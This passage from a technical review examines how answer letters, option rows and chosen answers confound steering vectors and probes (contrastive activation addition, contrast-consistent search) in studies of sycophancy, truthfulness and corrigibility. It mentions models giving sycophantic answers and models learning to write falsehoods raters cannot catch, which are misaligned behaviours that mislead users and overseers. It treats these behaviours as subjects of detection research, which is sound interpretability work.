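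| Letters and preferences balanced | 0.5 | 0 | $2c$ |

A small imbalance in the letters matters if the letter has a large effect. Suppose $a$ is five times as long as $c$. If the concept is under A in 55% of questions, the letter term $0.2a$ is as long as $c$, or half as long as the concept term $2c$.

The leftover matters more if the researcher uses this vector as a probe. Let $c$ have length 1 and be perpendicular to $a$. Leaving out the question and the preference, a state's score along the vector is

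$$(2c+0.2a)\cdot(tc+sa)=2t+5s.$$

The letter now changes the score two and a half times as much as the concept does, because the state still contains the full effect of the letter. A sycophantic B scores −3 and an honest A scores 3, so the probe wrongly ranks the honest answer as more sycophantic.

Assigning the letters at random doesn't fully solve this. With $N$ questions, $2q-1$ is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ in size by chance. If the letter's effect is five times the concept's, the letter term is about 32% as long as the concept term with 250 questions, and 16% with 1,000. If a researcher runs every question under both keys, $2q-1$ is exactly zero.

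Adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce the preference term, because $\rho$ stays the same. Such an imbalance is realistic. In one A/B test that Turner describes, Llama 2 7B Chat assigned an average probability of 80% to the letter that agreed with the user. The researcher can bring $\rho$ to zero by giving more weight to the few questions on which the model prefers the other option, if there are any.

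The same applies to the row and wording of the supplied option. If A is always at the top, $a$ contains the effects of both the letter and the row.

PCA can keep the letter component that averaging removes. With balanced letters and no preference effect, half of the differences are $2c+2a$ and half are $2c-2a$. Their average is $2c$, and they vary around it only along $a$. PCA usually subtracts the average first, so its first component would be the letter direction. Even without that step, the first component would be the letter direction if $a$ is longer than $c$ and perpendicular to it. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which PCA and the mean difference gave similar vectors, but in this example the two would be perpendicular.

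### Combining the letter with the key

The model above takes for granted that the state at the letter contains a concept term. The letter alone can't supply one, because A is sycophantic under one key and honest under the other. Let $k$ be +1 if the key puts the concept under A and −1 if it puts it under B. The concept is then the product of letter and key,

$$t=s\cdot k.$$

No weighted sum of letter and key can replace this product. If the state scores $\alpha s+\beta k$ along some direction, the two sycophantic cases (A under the original key and B under the swapped one) score $\alpha+\beta$ and $-\alpha-\beta$, which average zero. The two honest cases score $-\alpha+\beta$ and $\alpha-\beta$, which also average zero. The mean difference between sycophantic and honest cases is therefore zero for any weights.

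Before the first layer, the vector for the token A is the same under both answer keys, so in a counterbalanced dataset the mean difference for the concept at the letter token is exactly zero. If the difference is nonzero at a later layer, the model must have combined the letter with the options above it. For example, an attention head could use the letter to find the matching line and copy information about its text.

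Panickssery and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. They used PCA to project the states at the supplied letters onto two dimensions. In these plots, the states for A and B were always separable, which they call letter clustering. About a third of the way through the layers, the states also separated by whether the answer showed the behaviour, which they call behavioural clustering. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, behavioural clustering appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

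Behavioural clustering shows that the model has linked the letter to an option, but not which property of the option separates the states. In one of the corrigibility questions, the options begin with "Yes, I consent" and "No, I don't consent". Once the model has matched the letter to its option, both the concept and the word "Yes" or "No" are available at the letter. If the model also compares the supplied letter with the one it was about to give, whether it prefers the option is available there too.

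Yes-or-No questions have the same structure, with the polarity of the statement in place of the key. In Braun's example about willingness to manipulate people, the question is whether the model would say that it will communicate its true motives even if this harms its goals. "No" is the manipulative answer here, but it would be the honest one if the statement were about hiding the model's motives.

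Comparing the same letter under two keys cancels the letter, but the difference then contains the order of the options as well as the concept. If both prompts end in A, the sycophantic option is in the top row of one prompt and the bottom row of the other. In pairs that end in B, the order has the opposite sign, so using equal numbers of A and B pairs cancels it.

### Seven kinds of contrast prompt

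Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how much the design of the pairs matters. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Each prompt contained a supplied answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples for or against it, or some combination of these, which made seven kinds of prompt. They recorded the state at the answer token if the prompt supplied an answer, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt.

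On average, all seven kinds of vector raised the logit of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. No kind was clearly better than the rest. With each kind, steering shifted the logits in the wrong direction on roughly a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Yet the vectors themselves often differed. Braun and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The highest values, 0.61 to 0.86, were between prompts that all had a supplied answer and added an instruction, examples or both. The choice of questions explains little of this variation, since vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 questions with the same kind of prompt had similarities above 0.99.

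Braun and colleagues attribute the low values to which token the model has to produce next. Before the answer, that token is a letter, and after a supplied answer, it is whatever follows the letter. The two designs also leave different confounds in the activation difference. Supplying an answer adds the effect of the letter token, while giving an instruction adds the effects of its wording and of the letter it makes likely.

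The cosine similarities limit how much the vectors can have in common. If two vectors of equal length contain the same concept part, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine similarity is the square of the concept part's length divided by the square of the full vector's length. Under these assumptions, a similarity of 0.07 means that the concept part is about 26% as long as each vector. The steering test cannot show whether this shared part causes the effect, because it measures the logits of the answer tokens, and different parts of the two vectors could raise the same logits.

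Braun and colleagues then used only prompts with a supplied answer to look for properties of the data that predict whether a vector works. One was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each single difference and the mean difference. The single differences had similar directions in the datasets that were easiest to steer, but many were close to perpendicular to the mean in the hardest ones. Higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way.

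A second property was how well the positive and negative states separate along the steering direction. The researchers measured it as

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative states along that direction, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Better separation also predicted better steering. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a coherent direction.

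However, the letter can affect both measures. In the simple model with balanced letters and a letter effect five times the concept effect, each difference is either $2c+2a$ or $2c-2a$. Its similarity to the mean difference is only about 0.20, even though the concept has the same direction in every question. When the concept is under A in 55% of questions, the positive and negative states also overlap along the steering direction, as in the scores of −3 and 3 above. A dataset with low agreement may therefore still have a coherent concept direction, along with a strong letter effect.

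High agreement is ambiguous too, because if the concept is always under A, every difference contains the same $2a$ and agreement is perfect whether or not the concept contributes anything. Calculating agreement separately for each key would help, since a letter effect makes differences disagree only between keys, whereas an incoherent concept makes them disagree within a key as well. Tan and colleagues, whose work Braun's thesis builds on, found that models favoured particular tokens even with balanced training data, so answer tokens seem to explain part of the unreliability.

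### States before and after an answer

The position at which researchers record the states can matter more than the seven kinds of prompt did. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering method the same and changed only the text and tokens used to build the vectors. The researchers tried to make three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters mention a particular thing such as a cat, answer in a particular style, refuse, or give readable nonsense. They asked open-ended questions, and another language model judged whether each answer showed the intended behavior and was still normal, readable text.

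The prompt contained an instruction to answer in a particular style, such as one full of emoji, and the answer was in that style. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

| Source text | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The state at the end of the prompt, before any emoji had appeared in an answer, worked best, and states from the answer alone worked worst. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good source is a state in which the model is about to produce the behaviour. They call this an execution-boundary state. The percentages are the best results over many layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve. The state at the end of the prompt still beat the average over the answer when the researchers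 chose the settings on separate questions.

In a second experiment, the models completed 16 relations between words, such as giving "small" as the opposite of "big". Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that already contained it. But the two kinds of vectors differed in more than position. The first came from the last token of prompts with an instruction, three examples or both, while the second were averages over a bare question and its answer.

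A third experiment is more direct. Ye and colleagues took a vector $v$ built from prompts and answers and removed its component along a direction $u$ built from execution-boundary states:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma 2 9B, from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of these vectors' effect therefore came from a component they shared with the states before an answer.

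Contrastive activation addition records activations at the answer letter, when the model has given its answer but has not yet begun to justify it. The justification is the behaviour Turner wanted to capture, so the low score for the last token of a complete answer doesn't show that the letter is a poor place to record.

States from just before an answer also contain material unrelated to the target. One of the prompts for the target "dog" ends with an unfinished answer about feeling less stressed "with my". Its state reflects the topic of stress and the grammar of the sentence as well as the expected word. Ye and colleagues ran the same ending without the instruction and the examples, and subtracted the resulting state. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success rate of mean vectors from 60.1% to 86.3% in Gemma, from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama and from 58.4%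 to 72.5% in Qwen.

The closer match removes more of what the two prompts share, but it cannot separate the concept of a dog from the word "dog" that the model is about to write. A vector that only made this word more likely would also pass a test of whether the answer mentions dogs. This is less of a problem for the relations, because their answers differ from question to question. Averaging over "small", "light" and "cold" weakens the effect of each word and keeps the shared task of finding an opposite. In lettered questions, changing which letter goes with which answer weakens the effect of each letter in the same way. This is especially important just before the answer, where the states may be best for steering but also contain information about the letter the model is about to write.

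### Choosing and eliminating

Another way to control the letter is to keep the question, options and key the same and change the model's task. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to reason step by step and then pick either the correct options or the wrong ones. They also considered contrasting Chinese with English prompts, and direct answers with reasoned ones, but rejected both because a classifier could tell the prompts apart by broad differences in language or style.

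They ended every prompt with a token the models had never seen in training and recorded the state at that token. The states for the two instructions separated most clearly in the middle layers, and shuffling the labels removed most of the separation. But the instructions also contain different words, such as "correct" and "wrong", so the separation alone doesn't show that the states represent different ways of deciding.

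The researchers therefore swapped the new token's middle-layer states between the prompt asking for correct options and the prompt asking for wrong options while the model processed them. They converted every output into a list of correct options so that accuracy would mean the same thing under both instructions. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both instructions divided by the number it got right under at least one. The table shows percentages before and after the swap for a subset of MMLU and for MedQA-CH, a test of medical questions in Chinese.

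| Model and test | Accuracy, asked for correct options | Accuracy, asked for wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU subset | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MedQA-CH | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, MMLU subset | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM-4 9B, MedQA-CH | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

The swap clearly affected the answers, but the results don't fit the idea that it simply transferred one prompt's way of deciding to the other. A transfer should move the accuracy under one instruction towards the accuracy under the other. Instead, all eight accuracies rose above both original values for the same model and test. The scoring may explain part of this. Each instruction had two wordings, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right with both. A swap that made the model more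 consistent between wordings would therefore raise accuracy.

The content of the swapped state matters. Replacing it with zeros or with a random state from the same layer changed the responses much more than the swap did. On a scale where 1 means an essentially unchanged response, the median was 0.66 for zeros, 0.62 for random states and 0.88 for the swap. The swapped state therefore suits the question better than a random one, as expected, since it comes from the same question. Swapping states between two wordings of the same instruction would help show how much of the effect comes from the difference between choosing and eliminating.

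Gao, Liu and colleagues also compared their contrast with contrastive activation addition directly, without the extra token. Both vectors start from a prompt that asks for the correct option and ends in the correct letter. The standard method subtracts the same prompt with a wrong letter. Their alternative keeps the correct letter and subtracts the prompt that asks for a wrong option:

$$v_{\text{letter}}=\frac1N\sum_i\left[h(x_i^{\text{correct}},y_i)-h(x_i^{\text{correct}},\tilde y_i)\right],\qquad v_{\text{instruction}}=\frac1N\sum_i\left[h(x_i^{\text{correct}},y_i)-h(x_i^{\text{wrong}},y_i)\right],$$

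where the superscript gives the kind of option the prompt asks for, $y_i$ is the correct letter and $\tilde y_i$ a wrong one. They built both vectors from 50 questions, scaled them to the same length and tested them on MedQA-CH, one layer at a time. Subtracting the letter vector at strength 1 left GLM with an average accuracy of 48.9% across layers, compared with 69.7% for the instruction vector. For Qwen, the figures were 76.0% and 81.6%. When the researchers added the vectors at the same strength, the two methods gave almost identical averages.

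The choice of wrong letters may explain much of this gap. The researchers always used A as the wrong letter, or B when A was correct. If the correct letters are evenly spread, A appears in 25% of the positive prompts and 75% of the negative ones, while C and D appear only in positive prompts. The letter vector then points away from A and towards C and D, so subtracting it pushes the model towards A.

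The detailed results support this explanation. With the letter vector subtracted at strength 2, GLM's accuracy was exactly 21.48% at about half the layers, and Qwen had the same score at one layer. Both models would get this score if they answered every question with the same letter and that letter was correct for 218 of the 1,015 questions. The instruction vector avoids the problem because the letter is the same in both prompts of every pair.

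Gao, Liu and colleagues note that accuracy after subtraction measures robustness to the intervention, and a vector with no effect would leave accuracy unchanged. Higher accuracy therefore does not show that the instruction vector is a better direction for choosing. The vector also mixes the instruction with whether the answer follows it, because the correct letter fits an instruction to pick the correct option but not an instruction to pick a wrong one. Adding an equal number of pairs that end in a wrong letter would cancel this confound, because a wrong letter fits only the instruction to pick a wrong option.

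## What a probe can show about a concept and an answer

Suppose a probe separates sycophantic from honest answers with 95% accuracy on new questions. To conclude that the model represents sycophancy, a researcher needs three further premises:

- The activations contain the information. A very flexible classifier might instead work out the concept for itself from whatever the activations retain of the prompt.
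- The information is about sycophancy and not about something that varies with it in these questions.
- The model uses the information when it answers. A weaker sense of "represents" does without this premise.

The answer letter is in the activations, a linear probe can read it, and the model uses it to produce its answer, so it can meet the demands about location and use without the concept. The same is true of the row, which the attention heads in Chinchilla use to find the letter. A simpler probe or an intervention on the model therefore can't rule out that the probe is reading the letter or the row instead of the concept.

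The model's chosen answer explains the probe's accuracy just as well as sycophancy does. If the model answers honestly 95% of the time, a probe that reads only whether the supplied answer is the one the model would have given also scores 95%. The conclusion therefore assumes that the probe reads information about sycophancy, and accuracy on more questions of the same kind is not evidence for that assumption.

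### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true even when it says something else. They point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained on human ratings may learn to write false text that the raters can't catch. To avoid both problems, their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question, rather than on human labels or the model's outputs.

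The method has four steps.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Both are supplied answers.
2. Record the model's state at the last token of each prompt.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state.
4. Train a linear probe on the results. It gives each state a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer in the prompt is true.

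If $p^+$ is the probe's output for "Yes" and $p^-$ its output for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to zero, so it penalises this solution.

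Suppose the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" are each paired with the answers "Yes" and "No". Suppose also that, along the probe's direction, the word "Yes" adds 3 to the state and "No" subtracts 3, while a true answer adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. The average "Yes" state is then 3 and the average "No" state is −3. The probe subtracts the matching average from each state, multiplies what is left by 2 and converts the result into a probability.

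| Prompt | State | After subtraction | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, "Yes" | 4 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Cats, "No" | −4 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Sum, "Yes" | 2 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Sum, "No" | −2 | 1 | 0.88 |

For both questions, the outputs add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is $0.12^2$, or about 0.014. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. The average is 0.88 for the question about cats, meaning "Yes", and 0.12 for the question about the sum, meaning "No".

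Without the subtraction, the same probe would give "Yes" more than 0.98 and "No" less than 0.02 on both questions. It would answer "Yes" both times, with an average loss of only about 0.0002. The loss alone therefore favours a probe for the word "Yes", and the subtraction prevents this. The subtraction works only if the right answer varies. If every right answer were "Yes", the average "Yes" state would contain the whole effect of truth, and the subtraction would remove that too.

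The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of the model's preference for an answer, as long as the model would say "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others. This effect has opposite signs in the two prompts of a pair, so it satisfies the loss as well as truth does. The method itself therefore doesn't separate the true answer from the one the model would choose.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

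### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of words, and call it $h$. Let a probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then

$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h,1-h\}^2=0,$$

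so the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers simply report $h$. They also showed that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for an arbitrary feature without changing a symmetrical version of the loss. To do this, one replaces both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ on exactly those questions where the probe's answer differs from the feature.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, most of them on Chinchilla 70B, with 50 random starting points for each probe. In one experiment, they asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

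In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the supplied answer, since the prompt contains both. This is a simpler explanation than the probe detecting what someone else believes. Probes for sycophancy have the same problem whenever the sycophantic answer repeats a word from the user's message.

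The results varied by model. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, Alice had to state her opinion several times before it had a similar effect, and even then CCS found it from only some starting points. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her wrong answers on those questions, while the probes on the instruction-tuned T5 stayed accurate.

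A word like "Banana" is the same in both prompts of a pair, so it is not obvious why it should satisfy the loss. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers the explanation that a model may also represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. Let $s$ be +1 if the supplied answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let $w$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product $s\cdot w$ changes sign within every pair. It averages zero over all the "positive" prompts, so subtracting their mean doesn't remove it. In lettered questions, the concept is also a product of two features, the letter and the answer key, so a distracting combination can have exactly the same form as the concept.

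To remove these combinations, Laurito and colleagues first average the two states of each pair, which cancels the supplied answer but keeps the random word. They then sort the averages into clusters and subtract the means within each cluster. Among the "positive" prompts that end in "Banana", $s\cdot w$ is always +1, so subtracting the mean removes it. In Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively.

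On lettered questions, the repair's subtraction would remove the concept if the clusters happened to follow the answer key, because every A in a cluster would then have the same concept label. Laurito and colleagues say that their method requires the average of a pair to contain no information about the model's knowledge.

They also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most of the CCS probes on Mistral performed at chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned her opinion instead. They couldn't reproduce the company result on any of three models. Their method didn't make accuracy depend less on the wording of the instructions. With or without it, CCS scored about 66% on a set of true and false claims with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful professor.

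### Contrast-consistent search since 2025

More recent work explains why CCS finds such different things. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama 2 7B, removing one part of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained with only the confidence term reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical property of truth, reached just 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore depends on truth being one of the most prominent differences between the two prompts.

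This fits two earlier results. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy by taking the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, without using a consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS agreed on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that gives a ranked list of directions. It scores each direction by comparing the variation in the activations to the variation in the sums or differences within pairs. The pairs probably differ in a single feature if one score stands out, and in more than one if several scores are large.

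The problem also appears in COPA, a forced-choice dataset of questions about causes and effects. One prompt says that a bar closed and asks which is the more likely cause, choice 1 (it was crowded) or choice 2 (it was 3 AM). The supplied answer is "1" or "2", so subtracting the means removes the average effect of the digit. CCS still averaged only 59% accuracy at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem looked at the options with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant events, such as "His guests went hungry", from pleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. Controlling for the digit had not removed the effect of the options' wording, which was more prominent than the truth in this model.

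Schouten and Bloem got better results with a crossed design. They took statements that a city lies in a certain country and varied both whether the country was right and whether the statement contained "not". Their method found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, one followed the truth of the statement without the "not", and one followed the presence of "not". If only the country varied, the first two directions would track the same variable.

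CCS now appears mainly as a baseline or a starting point for other methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a newer method that doesn't use labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the newer method is right 90.9% of the time and CCS 63.0%, even with the best layer and the better sign. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on CCS. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in models' outputs, also includes CCS but uses labels to decide which end of the direction means "false".

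### Controls that separate the rivals

A hypothetical example shows what each control can detect. A user makes claims, half of which are true, and the model answers each by choosing "A. Agree" or, on the row below, "B. Disagree". The concept is whether the claim is true. Suppose the model agrees with 80% of the true claims and disagrees with 80% of the false ones, and the layout of the options doesn't affect whether it agrees with a claim. Four probes read the model's state just before it answers. The first detects only the letter the model is about to give, the second only the row of that option, the third only whether the model will agree, and the fourth whether the claim is true. The table shows how accurately each probe predicts whether the claim is true after training on the original layout.

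| Test | Letter | Row | Chosen answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same layout | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Random labels in training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Agree" and "Disagree" swapped, A still on top | 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Lines reversed, each letter keeps its text | 80% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Only questions the model gets wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| State recorded before the options | 50% | 50% | up to 80% | 100% |

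#### Random labels

Training a probe on random labels tests whether the probe has learned the concept by itself. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this control in *What are They Thinking?*, citing Hewitt and Liang (2019) among others. They train probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open models. For the control, they shuffle the training labels and test on the real ones. In a second control, they randomise the model's input text. In a third, they compress the activations and report good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights.

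If a probe's accuracy drops sharply with random labels, the probe depended on a real relation between activations and labels. But as the table shows, that relation can be with the answer letter, so a probe that reads only the letter passes this control as well as a probe for the concept does. Compression doesn't rule out the letter either, since a single weight could be enough to read it.

Their measurement before the first layer is more useful here. At that point, the vector at the last token contains nothing about the rest of the text, and their probes scored close to 50%. At a supplied answer letter, the same measurement would show how much the letter alone reveals about the concept. If the concept is under B in 55% of the questions, a probe on that initial vector can reach 55%, and any accuracy above chance there comes from a leak in the dataset.

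#### A new answer key

Training a probe under one key and testing it under another rules out that it is reading the letter, but only if the researcher also reverses the lines separately. Swapping only the texts doesn't distinguish a probe for the letter from a probe for the row, as the two scores of 20% show.

Burns and colleagues similarly trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on another with different answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. The probes were therefore very unlikely to be tied to the word "Yes", but they could still have been detecting the chosen answer, because the model has a preferred answer in every dataset.

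Choosing the sign on the test set can invalidate this control. Burns and colleagues report the accuracy for whichever of the two possible signs does better on each test set. This would turn the letter's score of 20% in the table into 80% and hide the reversal that reveals the problem. The researcher has to fix the sign using the training data, as *OpenHalDet* does.

#### Questions on which concept and answer disagree

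Of these controls, only the one that uses questions the model gets wrong separates truth from the chosen answer. In the ordinary test, a perfect probe for truth would score 100% and a perfect probe for the chosen answer would score 80%. But a real probe for truth makes mistakes too, so 80% accuracy could come from either kind of probe.

Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead models to answer incorrectly. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. With these prompts, CCS was right and UnifiedQA's answer was wrong on at least 12.9% of the questions (83.8% minus 70.9%), which would be impossible if CCS read only the chosen answer.

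This result depended on which part of the model the states came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The figures above are for encoder states. With decoder states, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did. States closer to the output were apparently more tied to the chosen answer.

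The experiment is weaker as evidence that the model's knowledge was more accurate than its output. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as incorrectly answered ones, so the effect may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers. This doesn't affect the comparison between the probe and the output.

The best questions are those the model answers correctly in a neutral prompt and wrongly under pressure. If the model answers wrongly because it doesn't know the fact, even a perfect probe for what it represents as true will be wrong. Another approach is to train the probe only on pairs of wrong answers, so that it can't separate them by truth.

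#### Recording before the options

A state recorded before the options appear can't reflect the answer key, which rules out the letter and the row. But the model may still be leaning towards an answer. Tang and colleagues' probes, for example, predicted the position of the correct answer before the model had written any options.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give another example, from open questions without options. They had three models answer each of 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset six times, with "I don't know" allowed. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct, and trained probes on the state at the end of the prompt. But the models abstained on most of the "unknown" questions (82% in Llama 3.1 8B, 92% in Qwen3.5 9B and 68% in Gemma 3 12B). The direction between the two class averages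 therefore mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would get right, even though it was computed from states that preceded any answer.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared the probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which is computed from the output alone and is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In Llama and Gemma, the probe was better than entropy at identifying which wrong answers were to questions the model sometimes got right. It was not better than entropy in any model at separating errors that the model repeated from errors that varied. A forced-choice experiment can easily include a similar baseline by measuring how well the probabilities of A and B predict the concept, since a probe that predicts it no better gives no evidence of information beyond the output.

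### Reading a concept and controlling it

The controls above address what information the probe picks up. To show that the model uses that information, researchers often steer the model along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that works best for reading a concept is also the one that changes it most.

They compared directions from the family

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

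where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average states with and without the concept, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the states vary within each of these two classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is the mean difference, the usual steering vector. When it is small, the direction gives less weight to anything that varies a lot among states with the same label.

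A balanced answer letter is that kind of variation. In the earlier example, with the concept under A in 55% of the questions, the score along the mean difference was $2t+5s$, where $t$ is the sign of the concept and $s$ the sign of the letter. With $\lambda=1$ and no other sources of variation, the adjusted score is about $2t+0.2s$. The letter's influence falls from two and a half times that of the concept to about a tenth of it. The adjustment needs counterbalanced questions, because if the concept is always under A, the letter never varies within a class and its influence can't be reduced.

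A direction that ignores such variation isn't always good for steering. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction a state has to move in to change class. Suppose the concept moves the state along $(1,0)$ and the topic moves it along $(1,1)$. A probe has to be perpendicular to $(1,1)$ to ignore the topic, so it uses $(1,-1)$. This probe reads the concept perfectly, but steering along it also changes the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

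Sadeghi and Becker tested steering directions for truthfulness, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA, and for sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They chose one layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the likeliest false one. For sentiment, they compared the probabilities of positive and negative words. They scaled all directions to cause the same change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

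The table gives the best AUC of a probe and the values of $\lambda$ at which probing and steering were within one standard error of their best. The unit $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The last column shows how strongly the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ steers compared with the mean difference.

| Concept | Model | Best AUC | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering effect at $\tau$ |
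|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 64% |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 100% |

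In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The mean difference itself was a much worse probe, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.89. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of the weak steering to the angle between the directions that probe well and the mean difference. Their cosine similarity with the mean difference is only 0.25 to 0.46, and most of their steering effect comes from their component along it.

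The size of the gap is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. With matching texts for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at $\tau$ then steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker.

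Failing to steer a model along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, since a nearby direction may work much better. A strong steering effect from the mean difference also doesn't show that this direction measures only the concept. Choosing a direction is harder when the answers are lettered, because the adjustment that removes the letter from a probe may also make its direction worse for steering.

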